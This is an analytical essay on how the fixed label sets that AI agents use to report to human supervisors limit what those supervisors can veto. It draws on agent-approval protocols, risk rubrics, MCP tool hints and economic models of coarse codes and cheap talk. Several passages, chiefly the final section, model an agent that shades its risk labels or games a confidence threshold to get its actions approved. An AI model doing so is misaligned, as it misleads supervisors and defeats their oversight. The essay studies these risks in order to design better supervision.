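# Coarse reporting vocabularies between AI agents and their supervisors

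## How a fixed set of labels limits what a supervisor can veto

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or moving money. Many agents work under a supervisor, a person who reads the agent's reports and can approve or stop its proposed actions. The full record of an agent's work can run to thousands of lines, so the supervisor usually gets a much shorter report in a fixed set of terms, such as a risk level, a word for how sure the agent is, a one-line summary or a yes-or-no prompt. This set of terms is the agent's reporting vocabulary. It is nearly always a coarse code, meaning it has fewer labels than there are cases to report, so different cases get the same label. Statisticians and economists worked out much of the theory of such codes decades before AI agents existed, and courts, hospitals and intelligence services have long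 experience with them. It is less clear whether a richer report, with more labels, fields or evidence, gives the supervisor more control over the agent.

*A2H* (Liang, Cui et al., 2026) proposes a protocol, called A2H for "agent-to-human", for agents that need to reach a person, and follows one approval request through a simulated case. An agent that looks after an online business's checkout service finds a fix for a memory leak and changes a configuration file. To apply the change, it has to restart the production cluster, the machines that serve real customers. The protocol's command list flags the restart command as critical, so the agent suspends its work and sends a "Risk Alert" card over Slack to Bob, a senior engineer. The card shows the lines the agent changed and a red button for approving the restart. Bob reads the changes and clicks the button, the agent receives the value TRUE,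 and the restart goes ahead.

The restart command was classed as a "critical action", and A2H accepts only ALLOW or DENY in reply to a permission request. Bob could veto the restart, but he could not use the same reply to order a slower one, one machine at a time. The card also showed him the changes. With the flag alone, he would have received the same message for a restart at three in the morning as for one during the busiest sale of the year.

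### Three vocabularies in use

The flag on the restart command is one of three triggers in A2H for asking a human. An agent also asks when its confidence in its next step falls below a threshold (0.8 in the simulated case), and when it has looped or used up its allowed reasoning steps. These triggers sort situations by the reason for asking, and any action that sets off none of them goes ahead without the supervisor hearing about it.

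AgentTrust, a program that checks an agent's actions before they run, rates their risk as NONE, LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) gives the rubric he used to label the program's test cases. If nobody can undo the action without outside help such as a backup, the level is at least HIGH. The level rises by one step each time the action reaches further, from the project's own folder to the user's other files, to the operating system, to remote machines. It rises again if the action touches passwords or keys. The rubric then assigns the verdict "allow" to NONE and LOW, "warn" to MEDIUM, and "block" to HIGH and CRITICAL. Cases where the rubric's steps conflict go to review, which may be by a human.

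Yang chose his test cases so that harmless and harmful actions look alike. The same delete command gets "allow" when its target is a folder of downloaded packages, which anyone can download again, and "block" when its target is the entire disk. This distinction is useful, but the rubric's first step also requires a rating of at least HIGH for deleting a scratch file that has no backup and that nobody will miss, so deleting that file gets the same "block" as wiping the disk.

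A third kind of vocabulary comes from the tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. A program called the server offers the tools, and the user's application, called the client, lets the model use them. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The definitions and defaults below come from the specification's November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no changes to them in the July 2026 revision. The examples in the last column come from a review of the hints on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

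| Hint | Meaning of "yes" | Default if the server gives none | What a client might do on "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | No | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy things, where "no" means that it only adds | Yes | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | Retry after a failure |
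| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

The blog post calls these four hints a "basic risk vocabulary". They are coarse because a server attaches them to a tool, not to each use of it. A tool for deleting files carries the same hints whether the file is a temporary copy or the company's accounts. According to the post, no MCP client showed the hints to users in approval prompts as of March 2026. Clients that use the hints mostly do so to determine whether a prompt appears.

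Besides labels, the specification in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that clients show the user the tool's inputs before the call. It strictly requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted, since a server can declare a tool read-only and delete files with it anyway. An interest group at Model Context Protocol is now assessing whether the four hints are adequate.

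### Counting the rules a supervisor can follow

Suppose there are N kinds of action and K labels, and each kind of action always gets the same label. The labels then partition the kinds of action into groups that do not overlap, one for each label. For example, the four yes-or-no MCP hints divide tools into ten groups rather than sixteen, because "destructive" and "idempotent" have a meaning only for tools that are not read-only. Two of the groups contain read-only tools, and the other eight contain the rest.

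A veto rule specifies, for each kind of action, whether to approve or stop it. A supervisor who can tell all N kinds apart has two choices for each, which makes 2^N possible rules. If the supervisor sees only which of K labels an action has, there are 2^K possible rules, because actions that share a label must get the same decision.

Take eight things that the agent in charge of the checkout service might do, under three labels:

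| Label | Actions reported under it |
|---|---|
| Low risk | Read the logs; run the tests; delete the downloaded packages |
| Medium risk | Install a package; edit a configuration file; restart the test server |
| High risk | Restart the production service; delete the customer database |

Eight actions allow 2^8 = 256 veto rules, but three labels allow only 2^3 = 8. Bob can't, for example, approve everything except the deletion of the customer database, a rule that almost anyone in his position would want. The restart has the same label as the deletion, so he has to approve both or veto both.

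The loss from a coarse label depends on the mix of cases it covers. Suppose that out of 100 requests labeled "high risk", 95 are restarts, each worth 1 unit to the business, and 5 are deletions, each doing 30 units of harm. Approving them all yields 95 − 150 = −55, so a sensible supervisor stops them all and forgoes 95 units of useful work. If each deletion did only 10 units of harm, approving them all would yield 95 − 50 = 45, so the supervisor would approve them all, including the deletions. In general, if the good actions under a label are worth G in total and the bad ones do H in total harm, the supervisor loses the smaller of G and H compared with being able to tell them apart. Approving some requests at random does not help, because the average result lies between those of approving everything and stopping everything.

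Two labels are enough for one supervisor with one settled rule, provided that they mean "approve this" and "stop this" and that whoever assigns them knows the rule and applies it faithfully, so the count alone is not a reason to add labels. Problems arise when supervisors differ, when circumstances change what a supervisor wants, or when the designer of the vocabulary guessed wrong. Economists have studied where to draw the lines when the number of labels is limited. The count also applies only if the supervisor sees nothing but the label. Bob saw the changed lines, and a supervisor who opens the evidence for each request is no longer limited by the label, though checking the evidence takes time.

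### When a finer report helps

One partition is finer than another if it splits some of the other's groups and leaves the rest unchanged. Giving database deletion its own label makes the partition above finer. This raises the number of rules from 8 to 16, and the rule Bob wants is now one of them. A finer partition cannot hurt a reader who uses it rationally and can read it without extra time or effort, because that reader can always ignore the new distinction and act as before.

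The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result in the early 1950s, and it also covers reports that contain errors. If someone could produce report B from report A alone, by merging labels or swapping some of them at random, then no reader does better with B than with A, whatever the reader's aims. Blackwell also proved the converse, so if neither report can be produced from the other in this way, some readers do better with A and some with B.

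Replacing a set of labels with a longer one may not give a finer partition of the actions, so a supervisor can have more rules to choose from and still lose some. If the agent labels the same eight actions by type (reading and testing, installing and editing, restarting, deleting), the four labels allow 16 rules, twice as many as the three risk levels. But deleting the downloaded packages now has the same label as deleting the customer database, which the risk levels kept apart, so the supervisor can no longer stop every high-risk action and nothing else. Bob's rule is not possible under either vocabulary. If the agent reports both labels, the eight actions fall into six groups, and the supervisor has 64 rules, including Bob's. Adding a field to the old report gives this finer partition because it keeps the distinctions the old labels made.

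Blackwell's result also implies that when agents assign their own risk levels, random mistakes make the report less informative. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested models on 328 records of agents doing something risky in simulated environments. When the situation was described in general terms, every model recognised the risk more than 98 percent of the time. When the models saw the actual records, the rate fell to between 60 and 88 percent. An agent can know that a kind of action is dangerous and still fail to notice that a particular action is of that kind. This matters for any agent that labels its own actions, although the percentages are old because the models date from early 2025 or before.

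The guarantee for finer reports rests on conditions that often fail when an agent reports to a person.

The reporter may gain from approval, whereas Blackwell's reports come from something like a measuring instrument, which has no stake in the reader's decision. An agent trained with rewards for finishing tasks does have a stake, as does an MCP server author who wants people to use the tool without interruptions. Each new label therefore also gives such a reporter another chance to choose a favorable label over an accurate one.

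Because reading takes effort, a supervisor with forty requests waiting does not read forty full records, and a longer report can push the important line below the point where the reader stops. Liang and colleagues want agents to contact people as seldom as possible to avoid overloading them. According to the MCP post, developers who use the protocol for autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on closed-off test environments, while companies that use it want more hints than now exist.

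The agent may also change its behaviour when the format changes, whereas in Blackwell's setting the cases stay fixed and only their description varies. For example, an agent that has to ask whenever its confidence is below 0.8 can come to favour plans it rates at 0.81, or can stop asking about things it used to ask about. The supervisor might then get more detailed reports even though the set of actions they describe has become worse.

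### What counts as control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it for what a machine must not take away from people, but did not agree on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began from the observation that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person can be present and able to intervene but still lack the information or the options to make a difference. Their example, borrowed from the weapons debate, is someone whose task is "pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

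Their definition has two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, so it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that did very well at telling wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, not by tracking wolves. A label can fail in the same way. Bob's "high risk" label would have been exactly the same if the agent had proposed to delete the customer database instead of restarting the service.

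The second condition, tracing, requires that every outcome can be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who works with an automatic collision-avoidance system and has a duty to check beforehand whether it will let him do what he ought to do. If he fails to check, responsibility for a later accident can trace back to that failure. If he did check, and the fault lay in the design, responsibility can trace back to the designers. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who approves a deletion because its label also covers harmless restarts may not be the right person to blame, since whoever drew up the labels also influenced the decision.

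The definition does not specify whose reasons the system must track. They may be a designer's or a legislator's, so a system could meet both conditions while the person reading its reports controls very little. It makes sense to also require that an agent's supervisor understands what is at stake in the decision, can change the decision, and does so when there is reason to.

The unsafe approval rate is the share of proposals that a supervisor ought to stop but that get approved anyway. A supervisor can bring it to zero by refusing everything, so it means little without the legitimate approval rate, the share of acceptable proposals that get approved. Yang's comparison of automatic filters on 300 test actions shows why both rates are needed. NeMo Guardrails, a tool for policing chatbot conversations that Yang adapted to judge agents' actions, let none of the dangerous actions through but raised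 a false alarm on 96.2 percent of the safe ones. A list of fifty forbidden text patterns raised no false alarms but missed 88.4 percent of the dangerous actions. The test by Tang and colleagues has a related gap because all 328 records were risky, so a model that called everything risky would have passed.

Even both rates together can mislead. If an agent proposes only acceptable actions for a month, a supervisor who approves everything unread will have a flawless record without exercising any control, so the approval rates of deployed agents are hard to interpret on their own. To find out whether the supervisor would have caught a bad proposal, someone has to plant one, or ask the supervisor afterwards what the action would have done. Time matters too. Liang and colleagues consider agents that work in milliseconds and people who take minutes or hours to answer. While Bob decides, the agent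 is idle and the service keeps leaking memory. A format that halves the unsafe approval rate but triples the reading time may lead the supervisor to approve requests in bulk by the afternoon.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require something similar for high-risk AI systems, which probably do not include an agent restarting a shop's servers. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. These duties are not yet binding because the 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's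 rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

The original wording of Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires that the overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". Someone who can decide only by label lacks that power, because each decision applies to every situation that shares the label. The overseer must also be able to halt the system with a stop button or something like it. A stop button on its own is a vocabulary with one label, and it allows two veto rules: let everything run, or stop everything.

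## Economic models of the best coarse code when both sides share a goal

The designer of a vocabulary with few labels must decide which cases share a label. Most of the economic theory on this decision is about firms, where colleagues who want the same result still cannot tell each other everything. Kenneth Arrow, in *The Limits of Organization* (1974), used the word "code" for the technical language that members of an organization learn in order to pass on information efficiently. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, turned Arrow's idea into a model for calculating the best code for a given set of cases.

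In the model, clients bring problems to a salesman, and problem x comes up with frequency f_x. The salesman passes each problem on to an engineer, using one of K labels, where K is the largest number of labels that the two can learn. The labels partition the problems, so the engineer who hears a label still has to find out which of the problems under it the client has. Crémer and colleagues call this work diagnosis. Its cost, d(n), rises with n, the number of problems that share the label, which they call the label's breadth. If label k has breadth n_k and comes up with frequency p_k, the average cost per client is

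D = p_1·d(n_1) + p_2·d(n_2) + … + p_K·d(n_K)

and the best code is the partition with the lowest D. One of their illustrations is a general practitioner who refers a patient to a specialist. The vaguer the referral, the more time the specialist spends finding out what is wrong.

An AI agent that reports to a supervisor is like the salesman, and the supervisor is like the engineer if he opens the record every time and keeps looking until he knows which action the label stands for.

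### Precise labels for common cases

Suppose that the agent in charge of the checkout service takes five kinds of action and has three labels for them.

| Action | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Read the logs | 0.50 |
| Run the tests | 0.30 |
| Edit a configuration file | 0.15 |
| Reset the test database | 0.04 |
| Delete the customer database | 0.01 |

Let d(n) = n, which holds if the supervisor has to go through all n actions under a label. There are 25 ways to sort five actions under three labels. The best one gives reading the logs and running the tests a label each and puts the other three actions together, so the supervisor goes through an average of 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 3 = 1.40 actions.

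This code fits Proposition 1 of Crémer and colleagues, who prove that in every best code in their model, no case under a broader label is more frequent than any case under a narrower one. The proof swaps two cases between labels. If edits had their own label and reading the logs shared one with resets and deletions, half of all reports would cost 2 more and 15 percent would cost 2 less, so the average would rise by 2 × (0.50 − 0.15) = 0.70. The same arithmetic works for any pair, so a swap improves every code that has a common case under a broad label and a rarer one under a narrow label.

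Proposition 2 is about how often each label is used. It requires the further assumption that each extra case under a label adds at least as much to the cost of diagnosis as the one before. Then a label that covers at least two more cases than another is used no more often, even though its frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all its cases. In the example, the broad label appears in 20 percent of reports, and the two narrow ones in 50 and 30 percent.

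In the example, the diagnosis cost is 5 with one label, 1.40 with three and 1 with five. If the five actions were equally common, the figures would be 5, 1.80 and 1. The first two extra labels therefore save more when a few actions dominate (3.60 against 3.20), and the last two save more when the actions are evenly spread (0.80 against 0.40). Crémer and colleagues prove in general that the more predictable the job, the more of the saving comes from the first few labels, so a large vocabulary is more useful when the job is unpredictable. An agent that mostly reads logs therefore seems to need few labels, at least if diagnosis is the only cost.

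### One code or several

Many supervisors receive reports from more than one agent. Crémer and colleagues model this with two salesmen who report to the same engineer and whose clients bring the same problems in different proportions. They prove that if nobody can learn more than K labels, it is best for both salesmen to use the same K labels rather than separate dialects suited to their own clients. With separate dialects, the engineer would use part of his limited vocabulary for labels that help him with only one salesman.

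Suppose that Bob, the engineer who supervises the checkout agent, also supervises a maintenance agent. Half of the maintenance agent's reports are about edits, 30 percent about resets, 15 percent about logs, 4 percent about tests and 1 percent about deletions. With three labels of its own, this agent can also reach a cost of 1.40, but its narrow labels are for edits and resets. Bob would then have to learn six labels, three for each agent. If the agents shared five labels, one for each action, he would have fewer to learn and the cost would fall to 1.

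Crémer and colleagues concede that the result is "too strong". If the number of labels had no fixed limit but each extra label took some effort to learn, the salesmen would share most labels and keep a few of their own for problems that one of them meets much more often. More generally, each additional dialect adds less benefit than the one before.

Separate codes become attractive when each reporter has its own reader. If Bob and a colleague each supervise one agent and can each learn three labels, two separate codes cost 1.40 per report. The best shared three-label code costs 1.675 because it has to suit both mixes of actions, but it lets each supervisor take over the other's reports. Crémer and colleagues find that a common code is more likely to be worth its vagueness when there is much to gain from working together, when diagnosis is cheap, and when the two mixes are similar. In intermediate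 cases, a firm can keep separate codes and pay a translator. In their theory, translating is one of the things managers do. In *Organizational Languages*, Wernerfelt (2004) had already studied when people with common preferences use one code and when they use several, but Crémer and colleagues note that he did not link codes to the structure of the firm.

By this reasoning, the Model Context Protocol's four hints are vague because they are a common code, which has to suit every tool that any server offers.

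Two groups can also use the same word for different sets of cases. Crémer and colleagues describe how, on 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over the no-fly zone in Iraq, killing everyone aboard. The Air Force understood "aircraft" in its orders to include helicopters, and the Army did not. So the Army pilots did not think they were breaking the rules for the zone, and the Air Force pilots did not expect American helicopters there. A supervisor of several agents faces a smaller version of this risk. For example, the A2H protocol treats a command as critical if it is on a list, whereas in AgentTrust CRITICAL is the highest of five levels.

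### A supervisor who decides on the label alone

Crémer and colleagues assume that serving clients is valuable enough that the engineer always keeps looking until he finds the true problem. A vague label therefore slows him down but never leads him to a wrong decision. But a supervisor with other work to do may not investigate, and may approve or stop the action based on the label alone.

Suppose each of the first four actions is worth 1 if it goes ahead, and deleting the customer database causes a loss of L. Under the best code, the broad label covers edits, resets and deletions. Approving everything under it gains 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19 per report and loses 0.01 × L. A supervisor who decides on the label alone approves it if L is below 19, and every deletion goes through. If L is above 19, he stops everything under the label, including the edits and resets.

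Giving deletions their own label solves this but leaves only two labels for the other four actions. The split with the lowest cost of diagnosis gives reading the logs its own label and groups tests, edits and resets, which raises that cost from 1.40 to 1.98. A code that pairs deletions with resets falls between these two codes.

| Labels | Cost of diagnosis for a reader who always finds the true case | Most that a supervisor can lose by deciding on the label alone |
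|---|---|---|
| Logs; tests; edits, resets and deletions | 1.40 | 0.19 |
| Logs; tests and edits; resets and deletions | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Logs; tests, edits and resets; deletions | 1.98 | 0 |

The middle code looks like a good compromise. The diligent reader loses only 0.10 more with it than with the best code, and a supervisor who never looks loses at most the value of the resets, which he stops along with the deletions once L is above 4.

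The middle code also holds up better when the agent makes mistakes. Suppose L is 100 and in one deletion out of five the agent believes it is resetting the test database when it is connected to the real one. Under the code with a separate label for deletions, the agent reports these cases under the same label as tests and edits, so the supervisor approves them, at a loss of 0.2 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.20 per report. This is slightly worse than the 0.19 he would lose with the coarsest of the three arrangements for deletions. Under the middle code the mistake makes no difference, because resets and deletions share a label and he stops both. An error rate of one in five is within the range that Tang and colleagues found. A precise label for a dangerous action is less useful when the agent often fails to recognise the action, so it can be safer to give two easily confused actions the same label.

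### Grouping cases that call for the same response

In *Broad Terms and Organizational Codes*, Sobel (2016) rebuilt the model so that the reader hears a label and chooses a response. The cases are points on a line from 0 to 1, and both sides bear a loss that depends on the response and the true case. The cost of a label therefore depends on which cases share it, whereas in the model of Crémer and colleagues it depends only on how many do. Sobel proved that no decision problem produces a cost that depends only on how many cases share the label, except the trivial one in which every label costs the same.

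With this change, labels work more like ordinary words, which usually cover similar things. If, roughly speaking, higher cases call for higher responses, there is a best code in which each label covers one unbroken stretch of the line. In the older model of Crémer and colleagues, one label may instead cover both ends of the line because cases at both ends are common.

The rule that common cases get precise labels no longer holds in general. In one of Sobel's examples, cases lie on a line from 0 to 1 and are all equally common. The ideal response to a case is its position plus one half, but no response can exceed 1, so the best available response to every case in the upper half is 1. With two labels, the best code cuts the line one third of the way up rather than in the middle, because precision is worth more at the lower end, where it changes what the reader does.

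A supervisor's veto has a ceiling of this kind, because he can do nothing stronger than stop the action. He therefore loses nothing if one label covers both dangerous and extremely dangerous actions, provided he would stop them all. Labels help him most near the line between what he would approve and what he would stop. A five-level scale that uses two levels for actions everyone would block has only three left for the rest.

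Sobel shows that the older rule holds under stricter conditions. If the loss depends only on the distance between the response and the case, and cases become steadily rarer along the line, then labels become broader in the same direction. The first condition fails for agents, because mistaking a deletion for a reset does far more damage than mistaking a test for an edit.

Sobel also finds that when everyone has the same goal and communication is limited, letting an informed party decide is better than sending reports to an uninformed centre, because some of the information gets lost on the way. An agent that fully shared its supervisor's goal and knew everything relevant could act without a supervisor. A veto is useful if the supervisor knows something the agent does not, as Bob might know about a sale that starts at noon, or if the agent's goal may differ from the supervisor's.

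### Stable codes that are not the best

Actions differ in more than one respect, so a line is often too simple. In *Voronoi Languages*, Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009) represent cases as points in a space with any number of dimensions, where distance measures how different two cases are. The reader responds to each label with a single point, a kind of typical case called the label's prototype. The sender chooses the label whose prototype is closest to the true case. This divides the space into cells with straight boundaries, called a Voronoi tessellation. Any case between two cases with the same label also has that label.

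In a Voronoi language, each side does the best it can given what the other does. The sender picks the nearest prototype, and the reader places each cell's prototype at the point that minimizes expected loss in that cell, which for squared errors is the average of the cases there. Jäger and colleagues prove that every best code has this form. But not every code of this form is best, so two parties with identical goals can get stuck with an inferior one.

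If two labels must cover a rectangle 1.2 units long and 1 unit wide, with all points equally common, cutting the long side in half leaves an average squared error of about 0.113. Cutting the short side in half leaves 0.141, roughly a quarter more. By their results, the worse cut is still stable as long as the long side is less than about 1.22 times the short one, because every small adjustment to the labels or to their interpretation increases the error. Both parties have to change completely and at the same time to reach the better code. A vocabulary for agents may therefore be poor, and small revisions may never improve it, even though the agents apply it faithfully and their supervisors have learned to read it well.

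Jäger and colleagues also simulated languages for cases that are not equally common. The cells were small where cases were frequent and large where they were rare. Since only distance counts in their model, a rare disaster ends up in a large cell with many other cases, like any other rare case.

Bauch (2023), in *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise*, added unreliable messages to this model. Sometimes the reader receives a different label from the one the sender chose, and neither side knows exactly how often this happens. If both prepare for the worst case, the sender has no reason to change the way he labels. But the reader reacts to a label less than he had planned to before it arrived, and stays closer to what he would have done without a report. A supervisor who does not know how often an agent gets its labels wrong may therefore rely on them less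 than their accuracy justifies, even if he trusts the agent's intentions.

### Weighing errors by their cost

Engineers have worked on the same problem under the name of quantisation, which means rounding measurements to a limited set of levels. Their theory includes stakes from the start. Place the cases on a line again, let f(x) be the frequency of cases near x, and let v(x) be the weight of an error there. The density of labels, λ(x), is the share of all K labels per unit of length near x. A label near x then covers a stretch of about 1/(Kλ(x)), and the average squared error within a stretch is its length squared, divided by 12. Adding up over the whole line gives

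D ≈ (1/12K²) × ∫ f(x)·v(x) / λ(x)² dx

Because the shares must add up to 1, more labels in one place mean fewer in another. Moving some labels can lower the total error unless f(x)·v(x)/λ(x)³ is the same everywhere, so the best density λ(x) is proportional to the cube root of f(x)·v(x).

Misra, Goyal and Varshney (2008), in *Distributed Scalar Quantization for Computing*, derived this rule for sensors whose readings feed into a calculation, where v(x) is the square of the result's sensitivity to small changes in the reading. When the calculation squares its input, levels placed by this rule cause about 35 percent less error than the same number of evenly spaced levels. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) calls the version without weights the "cube root rule" and contrasts it with quantile quantisation, which is designed to use all levels equally often.

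The cube-root rule gives rare cases many more labels than they would get if all labels were used equally often. Suppose eleven labels cover two stretches of equal length, one with 99 percent of the cases and the other with 1 percent. Using all labels equally often would leave the rare stretch with about a tenth of one label. Under the cube-root rule with equal weights, it gets about two, because the common stretch gets only about 4.6 times as many labels, 4.6 being the cube root of 99. If errors in the rare stretch weigh 99 times as much, the two stretches get equal shares, and if they weigh 9,900 times as much, the rare stretch gets about nine of the eleven labels.

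If errors in rarer cases matter enough, the finest labels should not go to the most common cases. In *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Matrix Multiplication*, Ang, Kim and Pilanci (2026) proved the weighted rule for a computer that rounds two tables of numbers before multiplying them, as language models constantly do. An error in one number is weighted by the average square of the number it multiplies. If the pairs are normally distributed with a correlation above about 0.58 in either direction, numbers far from zero tend to multiply others far from zero, and the best rounding levels are no longer densest at zero, the most common value. At a correlation of 0.9, they are densest about 1.3 standard deviations away on either side.

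The cube-root rule is exact only as the number of labels grows very large, so for three or five risk levels it is no more than a guide. It also assumes that a slightly wrong reading leads to a slightly wrong response. This is reasonable when a supervisor decides how long to check something or how much money to release, but a veto has only two outcomes. The rule may add nothing in that case because, as Misra and colleagues point out, a limited number of levels may remove all error when the result can take only discrete values.

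The best code also depends on whether the limit is on the number of labels, as in all the codes so far, or on the average length of a message. Misra and colleagues also solved the second problem, where common labels can have short names and rare ones long names. The best density is then proportional to the square root of v(x) and doesn't depend on frequency, because a long name for a rare case adds little to the average. Dilmé (2018), in *Optimal Languages*, reached a matching result in an economic model with a very large vocabulary. If the model penalizes only word length, all labels in the best code are equally precise however common their cases are, except that cases that matter more get more precise labels. Adding a penalty for vocabulary size, to reflect the effort of learning it for example, shifts the best code back towards more precise labels for common cases.

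An agent's reports seem closer to the second situation. Software can store thousands of labels, and plain descriptions such as "delete the customer database" need little learning. The supervisor's reading time is limited, but his average reading time hardly changes if one report in a hundred carries a long, exact description of a destructive action. The economic case for putting rare dangerous actions under a broad label therefore rests mostly on a limit that applies to people learning a technical language, and applies much less to reports that can be displayed as sentences on a screen.

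### Risk levels that combine likelihood and severity

Yang's rubric for AgentTrust leaves out how likely the harm is. Many other risk scales include likelihood, usually through a risk matrix, which is a table with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a label such as "medium" in each cell. Because each label combines likelihood and severity, the supervisor cannot tell from it which of the two was high.

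Tony Cox, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), showed that such labels can put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of his examples, which uses a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest rating for frequency, but the first leak counts as negligible in severity, so it is rated MEDIUM and the second is rated HIGH. The first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

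Cox also estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), which goes through Cox's proof, a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when the likelihood of hazards falls as their severity rises, and it makes some ranking errors even when the two are unrelated.

Even a matrix with two bands on each side shows how this happens. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with the cut at 0.5. A risk is rated "high" if both values are above the cut, "low" if both are below it, and "medium" if one is above and one is below. The size of a risk is likelihood times severity.

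| Action | Likelihood of harm | Severity | Label | Size of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

B has the lowest label but is more than twice as risky as either of the others. The three actions lie on a line where likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, and on this line every "low" risk is larger than every "medium" one. A supervisor who approves "low" and stops "medium" would approve the riskier actions on this line and stop the less risky ones. The matrix is more reliable at the extremes, because no risk labeled "high" can be smaller than one labeled "low".

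A negative correlation between the severity and likelihood of damage is plausible for agents. Developers protect the actions that could do the most damage with backups, tests and restricted permissions, which makes that damage less likely, while small mistakes in routine edits remain common.

The practical importance of this problem is less clear. In 2015 Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested the worst-case prediction on real data about infections from blood transfusions, where more severe harms were rarer. They confirmed that the problem exists but found its practical extent limited in their data, and advised people to keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to decide by the matrix alone. Their data cover only one set of hazards, and a supervisor who sees only the final label cannot follow their advice because he has no other information to use.

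Reporting likelihood and severity in two separate fields would let the supervisor stop C, an unlikely disaster, and approve A, a frequent nuisance, although both are "medium" in the matrix. B would still read "low" in both fields, so he would need narrower bands or the numbers themselves to see that it is the largest of the three risks.

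## Economic models of an agent that wants its proposals approved

In the last section's models, the reporter picks the label that helps the reader most. An agent with a stake in approval may instead pick the label that gets its action approved. Economists would say that such an agent wants approval. For an AI system, this is shorthand for a tendency to give reports that lead to approval, which is all the models below require.

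*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of a reporter whose interest differs from the reader's. The reporter has private information, nobody can verify the report, and the report affects payoffs only through the reader's response. Economists call this cheap talk. Suppose an agent knows the risk x of a proposed action, where x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The supervisor hears a label and chooses how much to check the action, on the same scale. His ideal amount of checking is x, and his loss is the square of the difference between x and the amount he chooses. The agent would prefer x − b, where b is its bias.

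Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), the reporter in effect divides the scale into ranges and reveals only which range the case lies in. The size of the bias limits the number of ranges, however many labels the form offers.

### How bias uses up labels

If b = 1/20 and "low", "medium" and "high" each cover a third of the scale, the supervisor responds with the middle of each third: 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6. An action with a risk of 0.36 should be reported as "medium". But the agent wants a response of 0.31, which is closer to 1/6 than to 1/2, so it reports "low". It does the same for every risk up to 0.38. A supervisor who knows this checks "low" actions a little more, which changes the agent's best choice again and moves the boundary to 0.42. Both boundaries keep rising until they settle at about 0.53 and 0.87.

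| Label | Risks it covers | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

At a risk of 0.53 the agent would like a response of 0.48, which is equally far from 0.27 and 0.70, so it has no reason to move the boundary further. "Low" now covers more than half the scale, which leaves a narrower range for "High". A report of "High" is believable because an agent with this bias gains nothing by exaggerating a risk.

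Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, derives the rule behind these numbers. Each label has to be wider than its neighbour by 4b, which is 0.2 here. If the narrowest of N labels has width w, then together they cover Nw + 2N(N−1)b, and this must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N labels are possible only if

2N(N−1)b < 1

With b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three labels and 1.2 for four. A form with ten risk levels would therefore carry only three distinct messages, and the other seven levels would be synonyms or go unused. A biased reporter could use all five of AgentTrust's risk levels to convey information only if b were below 1/40. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the label gives the supervisor no information.

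Equilibria with fewer labels than the maximum also exist. In one, which always exists, the reporter's words are unrelated to the facts and the reader ignores them. Crawford and Sobel proved, under some further assumptions, that before the reporter learns the facts, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most labels. A supervisor therefore has good reason to want the third label, but adding a fourth to the form has no effect unless the bias also shrinks.

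He can do better by changing how he responds. The table gives his average squared error under several arrangements, all with b = 1/20.

| Arrangement | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.083 |
| Two labels | 0.023 |
| Three labels | 0.016 |
| Three labels, with the supervisor bound to respond 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6 | 0.011 |
| The agent sets the amount of checking itself | 0.0025 |

In the fourth row, the supervisor has promised to take the labels at face value. The agent shades its reports once, moving the boundaries to 0.38 and 0.72, and the boundaries move no further. Wolitzky points out that a reader who can commit to a rule makes more outcomes possible, because he no longer has to do what looks best to him after each report. The last row supports giving up supervision only if the agent's bias is small and the same for every action. An agent that wants no checks on deleting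 a customer database is far from meeting that condition.
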